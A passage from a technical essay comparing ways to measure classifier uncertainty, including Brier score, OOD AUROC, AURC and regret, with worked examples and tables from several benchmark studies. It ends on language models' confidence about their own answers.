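| Hyperbolic classifier | Measures distances to the classes in a curved space | 0.205 ± 0.009 | 0.861 ± 0.008 |
| Split conformal | Uses the set of plausible classes to measure uncertainty | 0.207 ± 0.009 | 0.780 ± 0.016 |
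| Energy | Scores the overall level of the logits | 0.210 ± 0.009 | 0.802 ± 0.013 |
| Mahalanobis | Scores the distance from the training classes | 0.215 ± 0.010 | 0.856 ± 0.009 |

The two rankings are nearly unrelated. Their rank correlation is −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with only ten methods. Taylor-Sensus does fairly well on both measures, with the best Brier score and the fourth-highest AUROC. But the Mahalanobis method has the worst Brier score and the second-highest AUROC, and temperature scaling has the fourth-best Brier score and the lowest AUROC.

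Some of these differences are noise. With three seeds, the standard error of a gap between two methods is about 0.007 for the Brier score and 0.01 for the AUROC, so most neighbours in the table have indistinguishable Brier scores. For example, the methods in the last three rows (Energy, split conformal and Mahalanobis) all add a step to an ordinary trained classifier without changing its class probabilities, so they should have the same Brier score. Their Brier scores and accuracies both differ slightly, which suggests that they come from separate training runs.

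Averaged over those three rows, the ordinary classifier has a Brier score of 0.211, compared with 0.189 for SWAG. But with the Mahalanobis score, the ordinary classifier's AUROC is 0.058 higher than SWAG's, a gap of almost seven standard errors. This reversal is probably real, although we picked it out after seeing the results.

I would be more careful with smaller gaps in AUROC. Ray and Srivastava report no significant difference in AUROC between VOLTA and the hyperbolic classifier, but the means they print are about nine standard errors apart, so either the test result or the standard deviations must be wrong. VOLTA's AUROC also changes from 0.802 in the main comparison to 0.833 in a later experiment on its components, a difference of nearly four standard deviations. VOLTA starts from features learned on ImageNet, an advantage the other methods lack.

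That later experiment is a clearer example of one measure changing without the other. When Ray and Srivastava removed a layer from the part of VOLTA that processes the features, the Brier score worsened from 0.200 to 0.223 and accuracy fell from 86.2% to 84.6%, but the AUROC stayed at 0.833.

The paper also concludes that there is a fundamental trade-off in which methods that separate OOD images very well are often overconfident on ID images. Its table gives little support for this. Dropout has the third-highest AUROC and the second-lowest ECE (0.019), although the paper's text puts that ECE above 0.04. SWAG has the highest ECE (0.094) but only a middling AUROC.

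### When a better classifier improves both

The two rankings agree more closely in a second study by the same first author. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) trained several kinds of classifier on CIFAR-10, all based on ResNet-18. The AUROC in the next table is an average over three OOD sets: house numbers, random noise, and photographs from 50 CIFAR-100 classes with no close counterpart in CIFAR-10.

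| Model | OOD score | Accuracy | ID Brier score | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | Variance between the members | 95.3% | 0.075 | 0.883 |
| Dropout | Disagreement between runs | 93.0% | 0.111 | 0.873 |
| EpiNet | Disagreement under random changes to the logits | 89.0% | 0.160 | 0.875 |
| Mixture of experts | One minus the largest expert weight | 88.4% | 0.172 | 0.705 |
| Plain softmax | One minus the maximum probability | 87.1% | 0.189 | 0.866 |
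| Evidential network | Lack of evidence for any class | 82.0% | 0.313 | 0.858 |

Apart from the mixture of experts, AUROC and the Brier score rank the networks in the same order, except that dropout and EpiNet swap places. The AUROCs of those two differ by only 0.002. Accuracy probably explains much of the agreement, because the more accurate models tend to assign higher certainty to ID images, which makes OOD images easier to distinguish.

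The mixture of experts has a better Brier score than plain softmax but a much lower AUROC. It contains five small expert networks and a gate that weights them for each image. Its OOD score measures how evenly the gate spreads those weights, which may have little to do with how certain the model is about the class. The usual softmax score might have worked better on the same model, but the study doesn't report it.

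Ray trained these models with one seed each, apart from the different seeds within the ensemble. For his own detector, five seeds gave standard deviations of 0.003 for the Brier score and 0.009 for the AUROC. If the other models vary by similar amounts, the gaps in Brier score are much larger than the variation between seeds. Excluding the mixture of experts, the AUROCs are all within 0.025 of each other, so the order of neighbouring models could easily change with another seed.

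An older study, *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023), supports both findings. It tested two methods that estimate uncertainty from a single run of a network, training on CIFAR-100 with five seeds and averaging the AUROC over five OOD sets. One of the methods, NatPN, provides two OOD scores. The first is the entropy of its class probabilities, and the second is an "evidence" score based on how densely the training images cover the part of the network's feature space where the input falls.

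Replacing a ResNet-18 with the newer EfficientNetV2 roughly halved NatPN's Brier score, from 33.7 to 17.1. (These scores are multiplied by 100, and the paper's printed formula omits the square, so they may not be comparable with other studies'.) The AUROC of the entropy score barely changed, from 87.5% to 87.8%, well within the ResNet-18's seed variation of 1.9 points. The AUROC of the evidence score rose from 81.8% to 89.5%. The improvement in the Brier score therefore came with a large gain in OOD detection only when the evidence score was used.

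The choice of score can determine whether changing the network improves or worsens detection. With a ResNet-50 instead of a ResNet-18, the AUROC fell from 87.5% to 85.0% for entropy but rose from 81.8% to 89.1% for evidence.

Charpentier and colleagues also varied the pretraining data for a ResNet-50 before attaching their second method, DUE. Pretraining on ImageNet gave the best Brier score and the best AUROC. Compared with no pretraining, pretraining on CIFAR-100 images with heavy added noise improved the Brier score from 47.4 to 42.5 but lowered the AUROC from 80.0% to 74.9%. Both changes were several times the seed variation one would expect in a five-run average.

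### What temperature does to each number

Temperature scaling is reversible, so it can change the Brier score only through calibration. For Ray's plain softmax network, it lowered the ECE from 0.022 to 0.015 but the Brier score only from 0.1893 to 0.1886.

Ray writes that temperature scaling leaves the ranking of the uncertainty scores unchanged. But his average AUROC rose from 0.8665 to 0.8681, which would be impossible if the ranking had stayed the same.

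His statement would be true with two classes. If the larger logit leads the smaller by *d*, the maximum softmax probability at temperature *T* is

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}.$$

A larger lead always gives a higher probability, whatever the temperature. Changing *T* therefore can't reorder the images or change the AUROC.

With three classes, it can. Suppose an ID image has the logits (2, 1.5, −10) and an OOD image has (2, 0.8, 0.8).

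| Temperature | Confidence on the ID image | Confidence on the OOD image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.624 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

At a temperature of 0.5, the OOD image gets the higher confidence, which is the wrong order for a detector. At 10, the order is right. We can see why by writing the maximum probability as

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{\sum_k e^{-(z_{\max}-z_k)/T}}.$$

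At low temperatures, the runner-up matters most, because the terms for classes further behind shrink fastest. The top logit leads the runner-up by 1.2 for the OOD image and by only 0.5 for the ID image. At high temperatures, every class matters. Since $e^x$ is close to $1+x$ when $x$ is small, the maximum probability for $K$ classes is then roughly

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{z_{\max}-\bar z}{KT},$$

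where $\bar z$ is the average logit. The ID image's top logit is 4.2 above its average and the OOD image's is only 0.8 above, so the ID image gets the higher confidence. If we swapped the labels and called the first image OOD, the low temperature would give the right order instead. Temperature can therefore raise or lower the AUROC, depending on which logits the OOD images produce.

The Brier score and the AUROC can also be best at different temperatures. Suppose the first class is correct for three quarters of the ID images with the logits (2, 1.5, −10), and the second for the rest. The average Brier penalty on these images is 0.38 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.52 at 10. The lower temperature gives much better probabilities, but only the higher one ranks our two images correctly.

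A developer doesn't have to choose between a good AUROC and a good Brier score. VOLTA uses a temperature fitted on validation data for its class probabilities and a separate, fixed temperature of 0.1 for its OOD score, so changing the fitted temperature after training affects the Brier score but can't affect the AUROC. VOLTA's AUROC was 0.833 with temperature scaling and 0.820 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Ray and Srivastava suggest from this that temperature scaling improves OOD detection, but they retrained the network for the comparison, so the difference must come from training or chance.

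Some other ways of recalibrating a classifier can do more damage to the order of the scores. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) describes a tumour classifier that assigns 70% confidence to every growth it calls malignant and 80% to every one it calls benign. If 70% of the malignant diagnoses and 80% of the benign ones are correct, the classifier is well calibrated, but all its malignant diagnoses have the same score. The example is about separating right answers from wrong ones, but an OOD detector that used this confidence would have the same ties.

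### Detectors that read a network's features

A detector doesn't have to use the class probabilities. ResNet-18 converts an image into 512 numbers, called features, and calculates each logit as a weighted sum of them. With ten classes, many different sets of features produce the same ten logits, and softmax then discards the overall level of the logits. A detector that uses the features or logits can recover this lost information without changing the class probabilities, so the Brier score stays the same.

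The energy score uses the level of the logits:

$$E = -\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

In the first section, softmax confidence was slightly higher for the letter T than for the seven. The energy is −6.1 for the seven and −1.1 for the T. A higher energy means the input is more likely OOD, so energy ranks this pair correctly.

The Mahalanobis score uses the features. If $f$ is the list of features for an image, $\mu_c$ is their average over the training images of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance within the classes, the score is

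$$\min_c\,(f-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu_c).$$

The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance to the nearest class, with more weight on directions in which the training images vary little. Suppose a network has two uncorrelated features and uses only the first to tell cats from dogs. On training images, the second feature averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. An image with a typical dog's value for the first feature and a value of 1 for the second gets the same class probabilities as a typical dog. But it lies ten standard deviations from the dogs' average, so its Mahalanobis score is 100.

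A nearest-neighbour score also uses features, but measures the distance to one of the closest training images instead of to a class average. Ray applied all of these scores, as well as ODIN, to the plain softmax network from the table above. The network's Brier score is 0.189 in every row.

| OOD score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 subset | Random noise | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 | 0.866 |
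| Energy | 0.838 | 0.855 | 0.948 | 0.880 |
| ODIN | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.958 | 0.887 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 | 0.897 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.607 | 0.575 | 0.856 | 0.679 |

The average AUROC for a single set of class probabilities ranges from 0.679 to 0.897, depending on the score. The nearest-neighbour score has the highest average, but most of its advantage over softmax comes from random noise, which few users need to detect. On house numbers, plain softmax is slightly better than every other score in the table.

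Using the features doesn't guarantee an improvement. The Mahalanobis score is by far the worst here, although it had the second-highest AUROC in the comparison of ten methods, which used a smaller network. Ray thinks a few directions can dominate the features and make the distances unstable. His own detector, GOEN, scales every list of features to the same length and adds features from an earlier layer. It combines the Mahalanobis score with two other measures, using a small network trained to separate ID images from house numbers and noise.

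GOEN's average AUROC was 0.948, but this can't be compared fairly with the results in the table. GOEN uses a different, more accurate classifier, and it was trained on two of the three kinds of OOD image in the test, although not on the same images. The CIFAR-100 subset wasn't used in its training, so its AUROC of 0.908 on that subset is better evidence that it can detect unfamiliar images.

Ray's main claim is that CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls the features of each class closer together, harms OOD detection. When he removed it, GOEN's average AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.948 and accuracy fell from 93.4% to 93.1%. However, he used a single seed, and the difference of 0.012 in AUROC is about what we would expect between two runs of the same method, given the standard deviation of 0.009. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that OOD detection can improve while classification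 gets worse.

Features that are good for classification can be poor for detection because a network may discard information it doesn't need to separate its training classes, a problem known as feature collapse. If a network ignores colour when it classifies digits, a detector can't use its features to identify an unusual colour. Charpentier and colleagues tested a constraint that makes a network preserve more differences between inputs. It improved OOD detection on simple datasets such as MNIST, but made the classifier less accurate on coloured digits, probably because the classifier began to rely on colour. On CIFAR-100, it didn't significantly improve detection.

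### Reading the two numbers together

We need a baseline to judge whether either number is good. We could compare the Brier score with that of a constant forecast (0.90 on CIFAR-10) or of another classifier on the same images. We could compare the AUROC with that of the same network's softmax score on the same OOD images. In the table, we assume an ID Brier score and an OOD AUROC for one network, and neither by itself shows whether a score measures epistemic uncertainty.

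| ID Brier score | OOD AUROC | What we can conclude | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The class probabilities are useful on familiar inputs, and the OOD score separates these particular OOD images from them. | The Brier score on shifted images, the AUROC on new kinds of OOD image, and the number of false alarms at the planned threshold |
| Good | Bad | The class probabilities are useful on familiar inputs, but this OOD score is a poor alarm for these OOD images. | Other scores on the same network, such as energy or nearest neighbour, and whether the OOD set contains familiar classes |
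| Bad | Good | The OOD score can rank inputs for review, but the class probabilities need work before anyone relies on them. | How much of the Brier score is calibration error, which recalibration can reduce, and how much is refinement loss, which may require a better classifier |
| Bad | Bad | This test supports neither use, and a weak classifier may be causing both problems. | Accuracy, whether training finished properly, and then both numbers again with a better network and a different OOD score |

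## Fourteen uncertainty methods: which inputs should a good score find?

A detector gets a high AUROC by ranking OOD inputs above ID ones, whether or not the classifier labels the inputs correctly. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues object in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) that this is usually not what researchers say they want. Most papers on OOD detection begin with the danger that a classifier will make mistakes nobody notices, but then test whether a score finds unfamiliar inputs rather than whether it finds those mistakes.

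### Four images, two kinds of label

Suppose a classifier has learned to tell apes from bears, and we give it four images. (The example is adapted from one by Jaeger and colleagues.)

| Image | Classifier's answer | OOD? | Mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind of bear | Right | No | No |
| Familiar kind of ape | Wrong | No | Yes |
| Kind of ape missing from the training data | Right | Yes | No |
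| Meerkat | Wrong | Yes | Yes |

A detector should flag the last two images if shifted images count as OOD, but the second and fourth if the goal is to prevent mistakes. Detector A gives its highest score to the meerkat, followed by the familiar ape, the unfamiliar ape and the bear. Detector B swaps the two apes. For OOD detection, B's AUROC is 1 and A's is only 0.75, because A scores the familiar ape above the unfamiliar one. But the classifier was wrong about the familiar ape and right about the unfamiliar one, so A's ranking is better for preventing mistakes.

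If we instead count shifted images as ID, as Zhang and colleagues do, both detectors have an AUROC of 1. Detector A's high confidence on the unfamiliar ape no longer lowers its AUROC, but the misclassified familiar ape still counts as an image the detectors should accept.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). The system answers only when an image's score is low enough. Coverage is the share of images it answers, and risk is its error rate on those images. We start with the lowest-scoring image and add one at a time:

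| Images answered | Error rate with detector A | Error rate with detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The AURC is the average of these error rates, 0.21 for A and 0.33 for B. Lower is better, and a random order would give 0.5 on average.

The AURC also improves when the classifier makes fewer mistakes, which matters because some methods for estimating confidence change the classifier. If we compared such methods by their AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, each would be scored on a different set of mistakes, and a method could score better by causing extra mistakes that are easy to spot. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the true class, scored better than dropout on this AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But dropout made the classifier more accurate and had a better AURC on both datasets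 (0.067 against 0.073 on CIFAR-100).

Jaeger and colleagues raise a related objection, that the Brier score and other strictly proper scores combine ranking with calibration and work only for methods that output probabilities.

### Softmax against newer scores

Jaeger and colleagues compared thirteen confidence scores on six datasets, using ordinary, corrupted and unfamiliar images. No method from the literature beat the maximum softmax probability across the whole range, whether that probability came from one run or was averaged over dropout runs. Methods designed for OOD detection did best mainly on far-OOD images.

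The next table compares softmax with the Mahalanobis distance for a large network pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to CIFAR-100. The AURCs can be compared only within a row, because the share of images the classifier gets wrong differs between tests. In the tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues left out misclassified ID images to keep the focus on the new classes.

| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
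|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Corrupted images | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| Unfamiliar members of known categories | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |
| House numbers | 0.456 | 0.470 |

A researcher who tested only the new classes from CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet would prefer the Mahalanobis distance, but on unfamiliar members of known categories, its AURC is more than twice that of softmax.

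Softmax may also be better than many published comparisons suggest. At the usual 32-bit precision, a computer rounds many probabilities near 1 to exactly 1, which creates ties. For the same kind of network on CIFAR-10, 64-bit precision raised the AUROC for separating right and wrong answers from 85.9% to 94.9%.

The AURC also has limits. It averages over every level of coverage, including levels at which the system would answer almost nothing, and Jaeger and colleagues accept that some users should look at a narrower range. They also accept that the OOD label is the right target in anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier and so no mistakes to count.

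### The best possible OOD score

The best possible score for separating OOD from ID inputs is the ratio of OOD to ID density mentioned earlier. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that flagging the inputs with the highest ratio catches the most OOD inputs at any given false-positive rate. Paplhám and colleagues use this result to compare OOD detection with other tests of uncertainty.

Invented numbers for digits (ID) and letters (OOD) show why it holds:

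| Shape | Share of digits | Share of letters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes typical of letters | 5% | 80% | 16 |
| Circle | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Vertical stroke | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Shapes typical of digits | 75% | 5% | 0.07 |

Flagging a shape adds the fraction of digits with that shape to the false-positive rate and the fraction of letters with that shape to the true-positive rate. If we must limit false alarms, we should start with the shapes that have the highest ratio, since they add the most letters per false alarm. This catches 80% of letters at a false-positive rate of 5%, 90% at 15% and 95% at 25%. The AUROC is 0.93, and no detector that uses only the shape can do better, because some letters look exactly like digits.

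This calculation doesn't use the digits' class labels. If we relabeled every digit as "odd" or "even", the classifier and its Brier score would change, but the ratios would not. A circle has a ratio of 1 even if the classifier is certain that it is a zero. A scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 may have a very low ratio, because few letters look like that, even though its label is uncertain.

A developer usually can't calculate the ratio, because it depends on OOD inputs that haven't arrived yet. A generative model estimates only the ID density, and Li and colleagues use an example to show why that isn't enough. The ID inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD inputs come from one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The ratio is $e^{2x-2}$, which rises with *x*, so the best detector flags the largest numbers and has an AUROC of 0.92.

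A perfect model of the ID density would instead flag numbers far from 0 in either direction. It would give −3 a high OOD score, although −3 is even rarer among OOD inputs than among ID inputs. Its AUROC is 0.86. Li and colleagues point out that a very inaccurate model, centred far to the left of the data, would be a better detector. Larger numbers are always less likely under such a model, so it ranks inputs almost exactly as the ratio does.

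Detectors that use a network's features have the same problem. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best separated a particular OOD set from ImageNet, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one network they examined closely, the directions that helped with one OOD set made detection worse on others.

### Regret

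Paplhám and colleagues argue that many measures of epistemic uncertainty estimate regret rather than the density ratio. Regret is how much worse a prediction is expected to score than the best possible prediction for the same input.

Let $p_k$ be the predicted probability of class $k$ and $q_k$ its true probability for this input. Under the Brier loss, the expected penalty is $\sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2 + \sum_k q_k(1-q_k)$, as we saw with the rain forecasts. Predicting the true probabilities makes the first sum zero, so regret is the first sum, the squared distance between the predicted and the true class probabilities. The second sum is the aleatoric part. Kull and Flach call the average regret over all inputs epistemic loss.

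In an example from Paplhám and colleagues, an image has a 90% chance of being labeled "cat" and a 10% chance of being labeled "dog", but the classifier assigns probabilities of 55% and 45%. Under the Brier score, the regret is 0.35² + 0.35² = 0.245, and the aleatoric part is 0.18. Under log loss, the regret is 0.29. If we count only errors in the predicted class, the regret is zero, because the classifier still predicts "cat", the more likely label.

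We can test an uncertainty score by withholding the predictions with the highest scores and measuring the average regret of the rest at every level of coverage. Selective prediction is the same test with the full expected loss instead of regret, and its usual measure is the AURC.

The two tests can favour different scores. Suppose one image is equally likely to be labeled "cat" or "dog" and the classifier gives each 50%. Its expected Brier penalty is 0.5, but its regret is zero. A second image is certainly a cat, and the classifier gives "cat" only 55%. Its expected penalty is 0.405, all of it regret. Selective prediction should withhold the first prediction before the second, but a score that does well on the regret test should rank the second as more uncertain.

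Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best score for any compromise between the two tests is a weighted sum of the true aleatoric part and the regret. Equal weights are best for selective prediction, and putting all the weight on regret is best for the regret test.

They also built a one-dimensional problem in which they knew the true curve, the noise and the density of training data. One region had a rapidly changing curve, another had almost no training data, and a third had a lot of noise. They then used the best score for each task to choose the 20% of inputs to reject. The regret score rejected inputs where the fitted curve was wrong, the OOD score rejected inputs where there was little data, and the selective prediction score rejected inputs in the noisy region. Only 26% of the inputs rejected by either the regret score or the selective prediction score were rejected by both. For OOD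 detection and selective prediction, the overlap was at most 1%.

### Four ways to rank the same methods

Measuring regret on real images requires knowing the true class probabilities. Paplhám and colleagues estimated them from images that many people had labeled independently. They used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They also used eight smaller image datasets, with subjects such as plankton and tree species, and a collection of faces whose ages several people had guessed.

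They tested fourteen methods, including ensembles, dropout, SWAG and evidential networks. For each task, they ranked the methods by how well each one's own estimate of epistemic uncertainty performed. OOD detection, selective prediction and the regret test used the same trained networks, but active learning, in which a developer chooses the images to label next, required retraining.

The table gives the rank correlations between tasks, using log loss for the images and absolute error for the ages. For the eight smaller datasets, it gives the median over the five whose regret ranking was stable between training runs.

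| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10H | Smaller image datasets | Face ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, two training runs | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Regret and near OOD | 0.18 | 0.21 (all OOD sets) | 0.64 |
| Regret and far OOD | 0.04 | 0.21 (all OOD sets) | 0.47 |
| Regret and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Regret and selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

On CIFAR-10H, a method's rank in OOD detection is therefore a poor predictor of its rank in finding regret. Random differences between training runs don't explain this, since two runs give almost the same regret ranking. Neither does the choice of OOD images, since the near- and far-OOD rankings largely agree (correlation 0.92).

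The exact correlations are less certain. If we treat the fourteen methods as a random sample, a measured value of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.4 to 0.65. The regret and OOD tests also use partly different images. Like the Brier score, regret is undefined for an image that belongs to none of the classes, so the regret ranking on CIFAR-10H uses only ID images, and we can't tell from it which methods give sensible uncertainty on OOD images.

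The results also depend on the loss. Under the Brier loss and the error rate, the correlations between regret and OOD detection on CIFAR-10H range from 0.22 to 0.53. The regret rankings under different losses correlate with each other at only 0.25 to 0.44. Someone who measures regret instead of OOD detection still has to choose a loss, and that choice can change which method ranks best.

The strong agreement between regret and selective prediction comes mostly from the data. People agree about most CIFAR-10 photographs, so the aleatoric part of the expected loss is small, and an image with a high expected loss nearly always has a high regret. For the median method, the correlation between expected loss and regret across images was 0.99. On such data, the AURC is a reasonable substitute for a regret test, and it needs only one label per image.

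Selective prediction fails as a substitute for regret when the remaining loss is mostly aleatoric. On one dataset of tree photographs, the rankings by regret and by selective prediction had a correlation of 0.98 when the networks trained on one label per image. Training on the full distribution of human labels brought the networks' predictions closer to that distribution, so regret made up less of the loss, and the correlation fell to 0.25.

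The most surprising result came from active learning, where Paplhám and colleagues used the true regret to choose which images to label, which no developer could do in practice. On the smaller image datasets, this did about as well as choosing at random, or worse, and standard scores such as entropy generally did better. The value of a new label depends on how much it improves predictions for other images, and labeling an unusual image with high regret may not improve them much.

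### How good are fifty opinions?

Even fifty labels give only an estimate of the true probabilities. If 90% of all possible annotators would say "cat", the share among fifty annotators would typically be off by about 4 percentage points. A network that predicted exactly 90% would appear to have a Brier regret of 0.0036 on average. This is negligible compared with 0.245, but it could hide differences between very good predictions. With only five labels, the apparent regret would be 0.036.

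Adding annotators would not correct a mistake they all share. If everyone takes a blurry deer for a horse, a network that correctly classifies it as a deer will have high regret. Some disagreement may also come from carelessness or poor instructions, so it doesn't depend only on the image. In the face dataset, people guessed how old someone looked, which may differ from the person's real age.

Paplhám and colleagues treat the human labels as a reference for benchmarking, and acknowledge that the regret they measure has several sources. It includes errors caused by an unsuitable network, incomplete training or too little data. More data would not necessarily remove the first two kinds of error, so regret is broader than epistemic uncertainty, if that means what the model could learn from more training data.

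### Nineteen methods on ImageNet

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, had already found that the best method depends on the task, although they did not measure regret. They tested nineteen methods, eighteen of them on ImageNet, across thirteen tasks. The methods' performance was at least somewhat correlated across most tasks, but OOD detection was the exception.

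Their OOD images were corrupted ImageNet photographs. The corruption lowered accuracy by 27%, so an ordinary network still labeled more than half of the images correctly. To score well, a detector had to flag those correctly labeled images too, and Jaeger and colleagues object to this requirement.

The Mahalanobis method was the best OOD detector in this test but could not separate right from wrong answers on ordinary images. Its advantage came from being the only method fitted to corruptions of the same strength as those in the test. With slightly stronger corruptions, it was no longer the best.

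The results for evidential networks show why the comparison has to include accuracy. These networks were considerably better than the other methods at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their classifiers were less accurate. The networks lost their advantage when Mucsányi and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answers left after withholding uncertain ones. Temperature scaling separated right from wrong answers no better than the ordinary network, but it had a much lower ECE.

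Mucsányi and colleagues also examined a common formula for splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Suppose two versions of a network both assign 50% to cat and 50% to dog. The formula counts all of the uncertainty as aleatoric because the two predictions are the same. If one version instead assigns 90% to cat and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but the formula counts about half of the entropy as epistemic because the predictions differ.

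In practice, the two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for every method tested on ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that the formula fails to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues reply that the two kinds may really be highly correlated, because networks often make their worst predictions on ambiguous images. On CIFAR-10H, the true aleatoric part and the regret had a correlation of 0.87.

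That reply is weaker for ImageNet, where Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that the data themselves account for a correlation of at most 0.45. But noise in the models' own epistemic estimates, which they used to calculate this figure, could make it too low. Paplhám and colleagues provide better evidence from two of the smaller datasets on which expected loss and regret clearly differ. For the median method, the best weighted sum of its two estimates was only 4% to 9% closer to the ideal than the better estimate alone. So the two estimates seem to contain largely the same information, even where separate ones could help.

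The correlations on CIFAR-10H's small images could be quite different on ImageNet's larger ones. In nine of the thirteen tasks, the rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less.

### Does more familiar data make detection worse?

Li and colleagues argue that even perfect epistemic uncertainty would not solve OOD detection. As a classifier sees more ID data, fewer settings of its parameters remain plausible, so its epistemic uncertainty shrinks. With unlimited data it would disappear, although OOD inputs would still exist. In their test with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training set grew, approaching the performance of a model with no epistemic uncertainty.

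Li and colleagues also give an example of feature collapse. They trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, training a network to be uncertain about examples of OOD images improved detection on most OOD sets but lowered accuracy on shifted images by more than 10%. AUROC does not measure this loss of accuracy, which would matter to a user who wants the classifier to keep working on blurry photographs.

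### Why uncertainty should still rise far from the data

Other researchers favour epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection because it should increase as inputs move away from the training data. The idea of regret supports this expectation. Calculating the regret of a single prediction requires the true probabilities, but we can estimate it from the disagreement between models that fit the training data equally well.

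Suppose two equally plausible models give "cat" probabilities of 90% and 10%, and we predict their average, 50%. Whichever model is right, the Brier regret is 0.4² + 0.4², or 0.32. If both give 90%, the expected regret is zero. Plausible models can differ more far from the training data, so the expected regret is usually higher there, even if the prediction turns out to be right. In the one-dimensional problem, Paplhám and colleagues could calculate the actual regret because they knew the true curve. Someone with only the 50 training points would have good reason to be uncertain wherever those points left a gap.

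The argument about unlimited data also depends on the model. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, only the last layer's parameters were uncertain. Enough familiar images can determine those few parameters, which then fix the predictions for every other input. A model that can behave independently in different regions would stay uncertain about a region with no data, however much it learned elsewhere. For example, many networks could separate cats from dogs perfectly and still disagree about airplanes.

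Every available class is wrong for a fully OOD input, so a warning helps the user whatever we decide about regret. Jaeger and colleagues count predictions on new classes as mistakes for the same reason.

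## Language models' confidence on unfamiliar questions

A language model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes. But if a question has a definite answer, the model's answer is either right or wrong. A model that also gives the probability that each answer is right becomes a classifier with two classes, and we can calculate an AUROC and a Brier score for those probabilities.

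For language models, the AUROC usually measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as in the tests of image classifiers that Jaeger and colleagues recommend. Right answers are the positive class, and "OOD" describes the test questions. Suppose a model learned to judge its own answers on trivia questions, and we test it on two trivia questions and two arithmetic questions, which are OOD.

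| Question | Confidence | Right? | OOD? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia 1 | 90% | Yes | No |
| Trivia 2 | 30% | No | No |
| Arithmetic 1 | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| Arithmetic 2 | 20% | No | Yes |

When a paper on language models reports an AUROC on OOD questions, the figure typically measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers among those questions alone. For the arithmetic questions here, it is 1. Using low confidence to detect arithmetic questions, as in the earlier sections, would give an AUROC of 0.75, because the model is more confident about its correct sum than about its wrong trivia answer, as we would want it to be. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) avoids confusion by calling the first measure "correctness AUROC".

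The Brier score is easier to apply here than with fully OOD images, because an unfamiliar arithmetic question still has a right answer. The two arithmetic answers in the table have a Brier score of 0.04, on the scale from 0 to 1.

### Predicting what a model knows

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied two kinds of confidence in models built by the AI company Anthropic. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when it judges whether an answer it has proposed is true or false. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer.

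To produce P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each question 30 times with some randomness, and trained an added output to predict the share of correct answers. P(IK) also depends on the text that accompanies the question. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question.

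They trained one version on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, a test of filling in a missing word in a passage. They trained neither version on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The table gives results for their largest model, with 52 billion parameters. A question counts as known if more than half of the 30 answers were right.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia training | AUROC, broad training | Brier, trivia training | Brier, broad training |
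|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

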